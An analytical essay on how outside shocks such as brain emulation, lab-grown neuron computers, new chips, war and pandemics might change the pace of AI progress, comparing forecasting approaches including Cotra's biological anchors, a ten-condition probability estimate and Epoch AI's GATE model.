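The cost has to fall from $100 by a factor of 7 for the mouse and 86 for the human. Between 1986 and 2025 it halved about every five years. At that pace it would reach the mouse budget around 2040 and the human one around 2060. To reach $1 by 2030, it would have to halve every nine months.

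Faster progress in brain mapping is plausible. A 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research foundation, estimated that a complete map of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $7–21 billion for proofreading and $200–300 million for imaging. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by one of the Wellcome report's authors, now suggests that the same map could be made in about five years for $100 million.

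The new route relies on three recent methods. Researchers can swell brain tissue to about 20 times its normal size, so that the connections are visible under an ordinary light microscope. They can give neurons protein "barcodes", which identify pieces of the same cell even when part of the path between them is missing. With newer tracing software, called PATHFINDER, people have far fewer mistakes to fix.

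Proofreading could use up most of the $100 million. According to the essay, PATHFINDER allows proofreading at 67,200 cubic microns an hour. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours at that rate. If those are hours of a proofreader's time, paid at $10 each, proofreading would cost $74 million. That leaves $26 million for everything else, about a tenth of what Wellcome expected imaging alone to cost. Barcodes might reduce the proofreading, but they have to get into nearly every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that one of the better delivery methods reaches 5–20% of the brain's cells.

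A human brain is about 2,400 times larger than a mouse's. Imaging a mouse brain would take 20 of the fastest electron microscopes about four years, so imaging a human brain in the same time would take 48,000. At Wellcome's prices, that would cost $480–720 billion, several times the budget for the entire map. The uncompressed images would take up 2–2.8 zettabytes, more than a tenth of the world's digital storage in 2025. Compression can shrink them 128-fold, which makes storage a much smaller problem than imaging.

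### What a wiring map leaves out

A brain map shows which neurons connect, but it doesn't fully show how strong each connection is or how a neuron responds to its inputs. Both depend on molecules that electron microscopes mostly can't detect. Researchers have had the roundworm's wiring for 40 years, yet one analysis that Zanichelli and colleagues cite suggests they need almost ten times as many recordings as exist to predict the activity of its 300 neurons well.

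Recording neural activity is harder in larger animals. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. In mice, the record is about a million neurons, a little over 1% of the brain. Light scatters too much for microscopes to resolve single cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. Researchers will probably have to learn how structure predicts behaviour in worms, flies and fish, where they can measure both, and then apply what they learn to mammals.

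The rules may not carry over. Carboncopies, a nonprofit that promotes emulation, helps run a contest with a planned $100,000 grand prize for the first person to decode a non-trivial memory from a static brain map. A model that matches a brain's recorded activity may still be wrong, because very different settings can produce similar activity. The Blue Brain Project built a detailed model of 4.2 million rat neurons and reproduced several laboratory results, but it inferred the wiring from statistical rules, and critics pointed out that this wiring may not match any real rat's brain.

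It may be easier to predict a brain's activity without copying its mechanism. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a network that, after training on 900 minutes of recordings from mouse visual cortex, could predict neurons' responses to new videos without using a wiring map. A Stanford project announced in November 2026 plans to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on five years of new data, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts that it is feasible or useful. Such models could help medicine, but by the report's definition they would be simulations, and they might fail in situations unlike their training data.

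### Running an emulation

The simplest common model of a neuron that fires, called leaky integrate-and-fire, treats it as a leaky container of electrical charge:

τ × dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R × I

Here V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ its resting voltage, I the current from other neurons, R the cell's electrical resistance, and τ the time the voltage takes to leak away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. A computer can update one such neuron with 4–40 calculations per millisecond.

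Philip Shiu and colleagues used this model with the fly's wiring map in 2024 and correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. The startup Eon Systems has since connected the model to a simulated fly body and claims it produces several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that Eon hadn't released the connection to the body, which was the new part. The model falls well short of the minimum for an emulation in the 2025 report, which was co-written by Shiu, who joined Eon. That minimum includes neurons with several compartments, connections that grow and disappear, and chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave.

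Eon said it would emulate a mouse within two years. That looks very optimistic, since nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, let alone worked out how its neurons behave. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that full emulations of the fly and the zebrafish larva are three to eight years away. The Asimov Press essay describes a human emulation as "likely in the next few decades".

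Computing power is less of an obstacle than data. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the mouse cortex, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a whole mouse brain needs about 10^14 calculations a second, a tenth of what one H100 can do, but 1–2 terabytes of memory.

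If memory grows in proportion to the number of neurons, emulating a human brain would take 1.3–2.6 petabytes. That would fill 4,500–9,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, which have 288 gigabytes each. Even if these chips rented for only $2 an hour each, as an H100 does, running one emulated person would cost $9,000–18,000 an hour. The chips would also have to exchange signals fast enough to keep up with a real brain. An earlier supercomputer simulation of a human-sized cerebellum ran 578 times slower than real time.

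Emulation does have one advantage over training a new AI system, which is that a working copy of an excellent scientist would already know how to do science, and developers could make as many copies as they had chips to run. But *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo that draws mainly on the 2025 report, argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work, even after someone trains a smaller network to imitate them. The cost estimate supports this. Emulation seems likely to matter to AI progress only if governments hold back other kinds of advanced AI for decades, or if work on smaller brains produces useful algorithms.

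### Neurons that play Pong

Researchers can use living neurons as computing hardware without mapping or understanding them. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs published an experiment called DishBrain. They grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a simplified game of Pong. Electrical pulses signaled the ball's position to the cells, and the cells' firing moved the paddle.

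The researchers needed a way to reward a dish of cells. They gave the neurons a regular pulse when the paddle hit the ball and an irregular one when it missed, on the theory that neurons change their activity to make their inputs more predictable. Over 20-minute sessions, the cultures hit the ball more times in a row after the first five minutes than during them. Control cultures that got no feedback didn't improve in the same way.

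The cells still missed often, and much of the criticism was about how the researchers described the result. They had called the cultures sentient, meaning that the cells responded to sensory signals and adapted. A group of neuroscientists replied in the same journal that the experiment did not support the words "sentience" or "intelligence" as people normally use them. The objection is fair, but it doesn't undermine the more modest finding that feedback changed how the cells behaved.

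In 2024, researchers from Cortical Labs and elsewhere reported that cultures of neurons improved more at Pong than three standard AI learning algorithms given the same amount of playing time. The company has an obvious interest in the result, and the algorithms become far better players with more practice, which a computer can provide much faster than real time. Still, the result is some evidence that neurons learn from less data.

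### What the CL1 and organoids can do

Cortical Labs sells a neuron-based computer, the CL1, for about $35,000. It keeps its cells alive for up to six months, and in 2026 the company showed one playing the shooting game Doom. A site in Melbourne runs 120 units, and 20 more began running at the National University of Singapore in August. The Singapore site may eventually have 1,000, according to TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers*.

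Most reports give about 200,000 neurons per unit, but IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) puts the 20 Singapore units at 16 million in total, or 800,000 each. If the smaller figure is right, all 1,000 planned units together would have about as many neurons as three mice.

Organoids are small three-dimensional clumps of cells that can contain several types of brain tissue. The Swiss company FinalSpark lets researchers experiment on them over the internet. In 2023 a team at Indiana University used an organoid to help tell eight speakers apart by their vowels, with about 78% accuracy. An ordinary computer did the last step, learning to interpret the organoid's responses.

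| | CL1 | FinalSpark organoid | H100 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | About 200,000 neurons | About 10,000 neurons | 80 billion transistors |
| Speed | Perhaps a few signals per neuron each second | Perhaps a few signals per neuron each second | About 10^15 operations a second |
| Lifetime | Up to 6 months | About 100 days | Nearly 7 years of profitable use |
| Power | About 25 watts, with life support | No comparable figure | 700 watts |

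The main argument for these machines is that they save energy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers*, Cortical Labs' chief executive has claimed that a unit uses less power than a handheld calculator. The company's own figure for a whole unit is about 25 watts, so the claim could be true only of the cells. Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, notes that the Singapore announcement contained no energy figures, and Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) found no published benchmark to support the claim.

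Without a benchmark, we can only make a rough estimate. Suppose each neuron in a CL1 fires four times a second and has 8,000 connections, which is probably generous for cells in a dish. If each signal across a connection counts as one operation, the CL1 performs 6.4 billion operations a second. An H100 performs about 150,000 times as many with 28 times the power, or more than 5,000 times as many per watt.

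A graphics chip does much worse when it has to simulate the neurons themselves. If each neuron takes 15–30 kilobytes, one H100 can hold 13–26 simulated copies of a CL1's culture in memory. Each copy would use 27–54 watts, or about twice that including cooling and the rest of the data centre. The CL1 might therefore use a quarter as much energy as the simulation, or save nothing. But AI developers want to run language models, and nobody has shown a dish of neurons doing anything close to that.

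Even if a CL1 could replace an H100, the savings would be small. An H100 uses only about $1,000 of electricity a year, while a CL1 costs $35,000 and needs new cells every six months.

### One-off gains and lasting ones

An algorithm borrowed from the brain would most likely be a level shock, a one-time gain of about ten months of AI progress if it cut the computation for training tenfold. It could become a growth shock if better brain maps led to new methods year after year, but so far brain maps have produced nothing like a steady supply.

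**Human emulation** could be a growth shock, since emulated researchers would add to algorithmic progress for as long as they worked. If they doubled the research workforce, they would save up to 3.6 months a year, as much as doubling every researcher's productivity. But the hardware would be hard to find. A thousand emulated researchers would need 4.5–9 million Blackwell Ultra chips, while AI data centres had 30 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, enough for about 21 million H100s.

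**Living neurons** could be a level shock if they cut AI's energy use, but where power is easy to buy, they could hardly save more than the week or two that free electricity would. To be a growth shock, neuron-based computers would first have to become competitive with chips and then improve faster than chips do, whose performance per dollar rises 1.49x a year. By most accounts, Cortical Labs' newest machine has a quarter as many neurons as DishBrain had in 2022.

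## Models that treat the shock as given from outside

Forecasters can treat an outside shock as exogenous, which means adding it to a model without explaining what causes it. They choose the shock's size and either its date or its probability each year, then run the rest of the model. This is a big simplification, but nobody has a good model of what causes a fusion breakthrough or a war.

### Cotra's price path

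In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her forecast became known as the biological anchors model.

She first estimated how much computation training might take using the methods of 2020. She based her guesses on biological quantities, such as the computation a brain performs while a person grows up (about 10^24 calculations) and the computation evolution needed to produce brains (about 10^41). She weighted the guesses to produce a probability distribution. She then projected the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms and the most anyone would spend on one training run. Together, these estimates give the largest affordable run in each year and the chance that it would be large enough.

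The projections follow set paths, so a user represents a new kind of chip by entering a lower price from some year onwards. In Cotra's central case, the price of computing halved every 2.5 years, the computation that algorithms needed halved every two to three years, and spending doubled every two years after 2025. Effective compute therefore grew about 2.5x a year, and a tenfold drop in the price of computing would have saved about two and a half years. The same price drop saves ten months at today's growth rate of 15x a year.

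In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar (2023) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute replaced some of these inputs with answers from a 2022 tournament of 169 forecasters, 80 of them superforecasters. The institute left Cotra's training requirements unchanged. With the superforecasters' median answers, the chance that enough computing would be affordable by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%, and the chance for 2100 fell from 78% to 61%.

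Effective compute has grown much faster than in Cotra's central case. At 15x a year, it grows as much in one year as she projected for three years after 2025. An outside shock would have to be enormous to matter as much as that error in the baseline. By 2022, Cotra had already moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040.

She also warned that her model probably underestimated the chance of transformative AI in the distant future, because by then someone might have found a completely different route to it. Users can enter a lower chip price, but the model gives them no obvious way to account for a route that nobody has thought of.

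### Switches, conditional questions and cross-impacts

A scenario switch is simpler than a price path because it specifies only whether an event happens. The random-future generator that accompanies Kokotajlo's list is a set of such switches. It draws each event independently, so he advised users to redraw any future that seemed silly. He found the futures generated with his own probabilities too crazy and concluded that those probabilities were generally too high.

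He also suggested a way to handle events that affect one another. The user enters probabilities for the next five years only, generates a future, revises the probabilities based on what happened in it, and repeats. A war in the first period can then make a depression more likely in the second. Kokotajlo made a separate random draw for each year to decide whether AGI had arrived.

Forecasters who answer conditional questions give the revised probability directly. A platform might ask for the chance of AGI by 2035 if a fusion plant is selling electricity by 2032, and the chance if none is. This is more demanding than the written reasons that teams gave in the 2022 tournament. Two of the reasons Hadshar reports can't be scored. One team wrote that quantum computing might greatly change the computing power available for training, and another wrote that a war could either halt AI or speed it up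 through an arms race.

However, two conditional forecasts can differ even if the shock has no effect. Suppose science as a whole is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, fusion has a 20% chance and AGI a 60% chance. If it is slow, the chances are 5% and 30%. Fusion has no effect on AI in either case. Forecasters who understood all this would still give AGI a 54% chance if fusion arrived and 44% if it didn't, because fusion would be a sign of fast science.

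Forecasting platforms usually cancel the half of a conditional question whose condition never comes true, so they hardly ever score forecasts of what would follow an unlikely shock.

Cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed in the 1960s, combines many such conditional judgements. Analysts list events, give each a starting probability, and fill in a matrix showing how each event would change the chances of the others. A computer picks an event at random, simulates whether it happens, adjusts the other probabilities, and repeats this for the remaining events. After thousands of runs, the analysts count how often each event occurred.

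The judgements have to be consistent. Suppose a useful quantum computer has a 30% chance of arriving, and a new chip material has a 20% chance overall, rising to 30% if the quantum computer arrives. The chance of the material without the quantum computer must then be (0.20 − 0.30 × 0.30)/0.70, or about 16%. Leaving it at 20% would contradict the overall estimate. The work also grows quickly, since 20 events require 380 of these judgements, most of them guesses. The method is worth the trouble for a handful of shocks, but it probably gives a false sense of precision for a list as long as Kokotajlo's.

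### Ten chances multiplied together

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made the most detailed attempt to include harmful shocks in an AI forecast. They wrote their paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, for an Open Philanthropy contest and used a demanding definition of transformative AGI: AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They split the forecast into ten conditions, estimated the probability of each if the earlier ones held, and multiplied the probabilities.

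| Condition | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running a human-equivalent AI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
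| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The figure for war combines a 40% chance of a relevant war with a 75% chance that such a war would derail AI, for a 30% chance of derailment. The main worry is an invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC is based. The pandemic figure is the product of two 95% chances.

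War, pandemics and depressions have little effect on the final probability. The chance of avoiding all three is 60%, so removing them would raise the result only from 0.4% to 0.7%. The first five conditions alone, which cover technology and production, multiply to 1.1%.

### Dependence and delay

A critic in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper objected that the estimate requires too many things to go right separately, when success in one area can make up for disappointment in another. For example, if algorithms turn out much more efficient than the brain, AI can be cheap to run without extraordinary chips. The critic compared the method to estimating the chance that five random numbers have an above-average sum as 1 in 32, which is the chance that all five are above average.

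One author replied that each figure assumes the earlier steps have succeeded, so they had not multiplied independent chances. Some figures would be far lower without that assumption. In another reply, they explained that they had allowed for help from earlier systems, such as better narrow AI or expensive human-level AI, but not from the transformative AI itself, since it can't help build the chips needed for its own creation.

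The reply answers only half of the objection. Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid if every condition is necessary, but the product leaves out any route that skips a condition. The critic described such a route, in which AI automates research first and uses the results to master physical work later. The author granted this was possible and said he was open to raising the 40% estimate for fast learning. He also called forecasts above 60% for algorithms completely reasonable.

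If the conditions overlapped as much as possible, so that any future meeting the least likely one also met all the others, the joint chance would equal the smallest figure in the table, 16%, which is 40 times the published answer. For the three outside shocks alone, assuming maximum overlap raises the chance of avoiding them all only from 60% to 70%. Correlations between technical advances could therefore be a very large problem for this forecast, while correlations between disasters are a fairly minor one.

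Delay is the bigger problem for the derailment figures. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count an interruption of a few years as failure because they think the other steps needed for transformative AI would leave no time to recover before 2043.

But the penalty should shrink if AI might arrive early. If AI were equally likely to arrive at any time in the 20 years from 2023, and a war would delay it by four years, the war could push it past 2043 only if it had been due in the last four years. With their 30% chance of a derailing war over the whole period, the chance of missing the deadline because of war would be about 5%. Their forecast for 2100 is 41%, so they don't think derailment lasts forever.

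They also advised readers who expect AGI within five to ten years to lower the odds of derailment, since there is less time for things to go wrong. The three outside shocks have a combined 40% chance over 20 years. At a constant hazard rate, that is about 2.6% a year, or 23% over ten years and 12% over five.

It is also uncertain whether a war or pandemic would delay AI progress by several years. If Taiwan's factories closed and the world's stock of AI chips stopped growing, algorithms might still improve 3x a year. Effective compute would then fall behind its usual 7.5x annual growth by about five and a half months for each year of closure. If algorithms stopped improving without more chips, the delay would be a full year for each year of closure. So a four-year delay would require a closure of at least four years. A short blockade would not be enough, but a closure could last that long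 if the chip industry were destroyed, because rebuilding it elsewhere would take years.

Pandemics look less dangerous to AI than the 90% figure suggests, at least if they resemble Covid-19. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since Covid-19 spread around the world in 2020. A much deadlier pandemic that kept engineers and factory workers at home for years would be a greater threat.

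### What has changed since 2023

AI progress since 2023 makes several of the technical figures look too low, most clearly the 16% for cost. The forum critic quotes Allyn-Feuer and Sanders as requiring software and hardware together to improve on existing cost efficiency, or on the brain's, by at least five orders of magnitude. With chip performance per dollar rising 1.49x a year and algorithms improving 3x a year, that 100,000-fold gain would take under eight years, arriving around 2031. If algorithms improve only 2x a year, it would arrive around 2034, still well before the deadline.

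This assumes that the cost of running models falls as fast as the cost of training them, which may not hold. It also does not settle how much computation a human-equivalent worker needs. The critic thought the paper's interpretation of the brain was far too pessimistic, because AI already matches people at some visual tasks with a tiny fraction of the computation that interpretation implied. At $2 an hour per H100, the $25 limit would pay for about 12.

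The 60% for algorithms also looks low. Metaculus predicts the first general AI system in October 2032, more than ten years before the deadline, though its definition is easier to meet. The 46% for chips and power should be higher because the computing power of AI chips sold has been growing 2.5x a year, despite shortages of grid connections and turbines. The evidence on fast learning is mixed. Language models have learned to do a great deal of office work from text, but the author's example was self-driving cars, which needed expensive practice on real roads and still learned more slowly than teenagers. Better language models are also weak evidence that anyone will mass-produce cheap robots.

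If the estimates were raised to 90% for algorithms, 70% for fast learning, 60% for cost, and 70% for chips and power, with robots left at 60%, the five technical conditions would multiply to 16%. With the original derailment figures, the total would be 6%, and removing the risks of war, pandemics and depressions would raise it to 10%. These shocks become important once the technology looks achievable, although they were almost irrelevant to a forecast of 0.4%.

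### Which comes first

A simpler model drops the deadline and asks whether the shock arrives before AI reaches some milestone. Let λ be the shock's hazard rate, the yearly chance that it happens if it hasn't already, and μ the milestone's. If both stay constant and neither affects the other,

chance that the shock comes first = λ / (λ + μ)

In any short period before either has happened, the chances of the shock and the milestone are in the ratio λ to μ. This ratio is constant, so it also determines which is more likely to come first.

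As an illustration, if λ is 3% a year and μ is 15% a year, the shock comes first with probability 0.03/0.18, or 17%. These rates are not estimates for any real technology. If the shock cut the cost of training tenfold, it would save ten months at trend, so its expected value today is 17% of that, or 51 days.

People also need time to adopt the technology. The delay has to come out of the time left before the milestone, not the time saved. A technology that saves ten months but takes two years to install doesn't set AI back by 14 months, though it may arrive too late to help. When the shock happens, the milestone is on average 1/μ, or 6.7 years, away. The chance that AI still hasn't reached it after an adoption delay of a years is e^(−μa). If the shock saves S, then

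expected time saved = S × λ/(λ + μ) × e^(−μa)

| Illustrative shock, with λ = 3% and μ = 15% | Adoption delay | Chance it acts in time | Time saved if it does | Expected time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm that cuts training computation tenfold | 1 year | 14% | 10 months | 44 days |
| Free electricity | 5 years | 8% | 8 days | 15 hours |
| Chip material that doubles performance | 15 years | 2% | 3 months | 2 days |

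The formula slightly overstates the gain, because a shock that takes effect a month before the milestone can't save ten months. For the algorithm in the table, allowing for this would reduce the expected gain by about 6%.

If the milestone's rate, μ, were 3% instead of 15%, the shock would have a 50% chance of arriving before the milestone, and a 43% chance of taking effect before it if adoption took five years. So someone who expects AI progress to take decades has much more reason to study fusion or chip materials than someone who expects AGI by 2032.

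When each shock is unlikely, the chance that at least one occurs can still be high. If ten independent technologies each arrive at a rate of 3% a year, their combined rate is 30% a year, and the chance that at least one arrives before the milestone is two thirds.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' figures imply a 2.6% chance each year that a war, pandemic or depression derails AI. At that rate, the chance of derailment before the milestone is 15%. Their own estimate of 40% is higher mainly because it covers 20 years.

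Constant rates are unrealistic. A fusion plant that could power a data centre is much less likely next year than in 2040, so using the long-run average would overstate its chance of arriving before an AI milestone expected in the early 2030s. The two rates may also be linked, since AI could speed up the outside research or draw money away from it.

### How often technologies jump

λ is the hardest number to find. One possible source is the history of other technologies, which AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined for sudden jumps. The researchers collected candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions, then looked for historical data. They ended up with 38 trends from 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives, chess programs and the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

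They measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. They classed jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and bigger ones as large. They also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning a clear break from a well-established trend.

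| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with a jump of at least ten years | 20 |
| Trends with a robust jump of at least 100 years | 12 |
| All jumps of at least ten years | 88 |
| Separate events that caused them | 63 |
| Events that caused a robust jump of at least 100 years | 10 |

Nuclear weapons produced a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, produced a jump of more than 2,000 years in message speed. But the study found no jump of ten years or more in chess ratings, particle accelerators, telecommunications bandwidth or, after penicillin arrived, American deaths from syphilis.

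The trends AI Impacts studied had an average of 0.001 large, robust jumps a year each. If 30 separate technologies mattered to AI and each jumped at that rate, their combined rate would be 3% a year, the same as in the arrival model. AI Impacts warns that its rates are at best a loose upper bound, because it chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, supports the warning. It reports big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies and gives a guess that about four of the 50, or 8%, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' own trends. It adds that even 8% may be too high.

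The study supports the claim that century-sized jumps happen but are rare. It can't show how often an outside technology changes AI. A jump on one measure may hardly affect the measure that buyers care about. For example, it isn't clear that nuclear weapons made explosives more cost-effective, at least at first. Similarly, a record-breaking fusion reactor could still produce expensive electricity.

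Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them harder to achieve in fast-moving fields. A ten-year jump in chip performance per dollar would require a sudden 54-fold improvement. A tenfold improvement would be worth less than six years, so it wouldn't make the list, even though it would certainly matter to AI developers. The study's rates therefore can't be used to estimate the chance of the smaller shocks that seem most likely to affect AI.

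AI Impacts doesn't count AlexNet, the 2012 network trained on graphics chips, as a jump of even ten years' progress in error rates. AI Impacts had only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with, and errors were already falling. Yet graphics chips are probably the most important thing AI has received from an outside industry.

Some of the events in the study also changed the speed of later progress, which would make them growth shocks. After the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. The highest known temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. A model that represents such an event as a single jump would miss most of the progress that followed.

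## Models in which AI investment and research respond to the shock

Models that take a technology shock as given usually assume that AI developers don't change their behavior in response. But companies would probably buy more chips if chips suddenly became cheaper, and researchers who received a much better algorithm might find it harder to improve on than the old one. These responses can make the benefit of a shock grow or shrink over the years.

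### How GATE works

The main example is *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which Epoch AI built to study how AI could affect the world economy. Spending on chips and on hardware and software research increases effective compute, which lets AI do more of the economy's tasks. Output then grows, and some of the extra output goes back into AI. An imaginary planner who knows the model's whole future divides each year's output among consumption, ordinary equipment, chips and the two kinds of research.

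Hardware efficiency, H, is the number of calculations a year that one dollar's worth of chips can do. It improves according to

growth of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

Here, I is yearly spending on hardware research, and θ is the general productivity of that research. The exponent λ determines how much extra spending helps. At GATE's default of 0.14, doubling the research budget speeds up hardware progress by only 10%. The exponent φ determines how much harder further gains become as H rises. Its default is 0.077, so each doubling of H slows progress by about 5%.

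Software efficiency follows the same law with the same λ, but its φ is 0.32, so each doubling slows progress by 20%. Growth also slows as efficiency approaches a ceiling, by default 100,000 times the starting level for hardware and 10,000 times for software. All these numbers are rough. The value of λ is based mainly on the history of Stockfish, a chess program, because Stockfish had by far the best data.

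Chips also become more expensive the faster the world adds them. With the defaults, adding a quarter of the existing computing power in one year costs about twice the normal price, and doubling it costs ten times as much as normal. Epoch AI made the cost rise this steeply because chip factories take about two years to build and depend on specialised equipment and materials.

Unlike better software, better hardware doesn't help chips that are already installed. Suppose a new material doubles chips' performance per dollar while spending stays on its old path. Suppose also that the stock of computing power normally grows 2.5x a year and that 30% of it wears out each year. If expansion carried no extra cost, the stock would reach 1.5 times what it would otherwise have been in seven months. With GATE's extra cost, this would take about two years, because GATE applies that cost to growth in computing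 power, not in the number of chips. This probably overstates the delay, since a factory that switches to a better chip doesn't have to double in size.

### Where each shock would go

| Outside shock | What a user would change | First effect |
|---|---|---|
| New chip material | Hardware efficiency | New chips improve; old ones don't |
| Algorithm from quantum computing or brain research | Software efficiency | Every chip does more useful work |
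| More capable researchers | θ for software, hardware or both | Research speeds up |
| Chip-making method that is easy to expand | Cost of fast expansion | The same spending buys more chips |
| Destruction of chip factories | Cost of fast expansion | The same spending buys fewer chips |
| Slow grid connections | Cost of fast expansion, as a rough substitute | The same spending adds less usable computing power |
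| Cheap electricity | Ceiling on hardware efficiency | None |

GATE measures research input in money and doesn't count researchers separately, so a user has to represent more capable researchers by changing θ. The planner also has foresight. If a user scheduled a better chip for 2032, the planner would account for it from the start and might put off buying chips in 2031. To simulate a surprise, the user would have to stop the run in 2032, change H, and run the optimization again from that point.

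Electricity prices hardly matter in GATE. Epoch AI derived the model's ceiling on hardware efficiency by assuming that chips of today's kind reach their best possible energy efficiency and that electricity costs 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Lowering that price to a tenth of a cent raises the ceiling tenfold, but hardware progress starts at the same speed. Once chips are ten times as efficient as at the start, the higher ceiling makes progress only 4% faster.

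GATE also limits the world's computing to account for heat, capping it at the level where chips would use about 1% of the energy that Earth receives from the sun. That cap is twenty billion times the starting stock and would take 26 years to reach if the stock grew 2.5x a year. The paper leaves electricity supply to future work, so GATE does not directly represent delays such as a data centre waiting for an electrical transformer.

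GATE also holds productivity outside AI constant. Cheap fusion power might make the whole economy richer and leave more money to invest in AI, but the model doesn't include that extra money. Leaving out such progress may make GATE's growth forecasts too low, according to the paper's discussion of limitations. Epoch AI left it out partly because productivity growth can make output accelerate without limit, which makes the planner's calculations difficult.

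GATE also measures all algorithmic progress on one scale, so it can't distinguish a method that achieves existing abilities with less computation from one that gives AI a new ability, as a learning method copied from the brain might. The paper cites evidence that delays in moving data could severely limit training runs somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 calculations. Faster optical links might relieve that limit, but GATE has no parameter for them.

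### Why a one-off gain can fade

Suppose hardware research spending grows at a steady rate g, regardless of H. In the long run, H grows at the rate λg/φ, because at that rate the extra spending exactly offsets the growing difficulty of research.

Now let an outside technology raise H by a small fraction x. Further gains become harder, so H grows more slowly than it would have without the shock, by a fraction φx of its normal growth rate. The lead therefore shrinks each year by

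φx × (λg/φ) = λg × x

The φ cancels, and the lead fades at the rate λg. If that rate is 0.2 a year, half the lead is gone after ln(2)/0.2, or about 3.5 years. The lead fades even though the new technology is never lost, because researchers in the world without the shock still have easier improvements to find and gradually catch up. H is always higher with the shock than without it.

If progress hasn't settled at its long-run rate, the lead fades at φ times the current growth rate. GATE starts with hardware efficiency growing at 27.5% a year and software efficiency at 70%. At those rates, a hardware lead fades at about 2% a year and halves in 33 years, while a software lead fades at 22% a year and halves in about three. GATE's ceilings would shorten these half-lives to about 15 years for hardware and a little over two for software.

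A technology might instead make research permanently more productive, multiplying θ by m. This looks like a growth shock for years but ends as a very large level shock. Progress speeds up at first, then slows as further gains become harder. It returns to its old rate once H^φ is m times as high as it would have been, so the long-run level of H is m^(1/φ) times as high. Doubling θ eventually multiplies software efficiency by 8.7. For hardware the factor is about 8,000, but achieving most of that gain would take most of a century, and the ceiling would limit progress long before then.

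| Shock | Lead at once | Lead after 5 years | Lead after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency jumps tenfold | 10x (10 months) | 2.6x (4 months) | 1.4x (6 weeks) |
| Hardware efficiency jumps tenfold | 10x (10 months) | 8.1x (9 months) | 6.6x (8 months) |
| Software research becomes twice as productive | None | 5.0x (7 months) | 7.4x (9 months) |
| Hardware research becomes twice as productive | None | 3.5x (6 months) | 9.7x (10 months) |

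The table shows how many months are saved if effective compute grows at its trend rate of 15x a year. The calculation leaves out GATE's ceilings and the time it takes to replace old chips. It also assumes that research spending grows fast enough to maintain GATE's starting rates of progress. Spending would have to grow about 16% a year for hardware and fivefold a year for software, which is implausible for software. If spending grew more slowly, software progress would slow and the lead would take longer to fade.

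The fading result also depends on GATE's assumption that research gets harder as total efficiency rises, whatever raised it. This may be wrong for many outside shocks. It makes sense if the shock gives researchers ideas they would soon have found themselves. But a new chip material might leave every planned improvement in chip design as easy as before. Its benefit would then multiply with theirs and wouldn't fade. So the gain from a better training algorithm from a neighbouring field seems more likely to fade than a gain from new physics.

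### When investment makes a shock larger

Suppose companies raise hardware research spending by ε% whenever H rises by 1%. The lead then changes each year by (λε − φ) times the growth rate of H. The lead shrinks if ε is below φ/λ and widens if ε is above φ/λ.

With GATE's defaults, φ/λ is 0.55 for hardware and 2.3 for software. Companies would therefore have to raise their research spending by about 5% to keep a 10% lead in hardware efficiency from fading, and by about 24% to keep the same lead in software. Chipmakers might well raise their research budgets by 5% if a better product brought in more customers. A 24% increase in software research looks much less likely.

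Better hardware can also lead companies to spend more on computing, whereas calculations of the time saved by cheaper inputs usually assume a fixed budget. If companies bought 2% more computing for each 1% fall in its price, doubling performance per dollar would quadruple the amount they bought. At a growth rate of 15x a year, that would save about six months, compared with three under a fixed budget. Eliminating the cost of electricity, which is 6% of the total, would save 17 days instead of eight.

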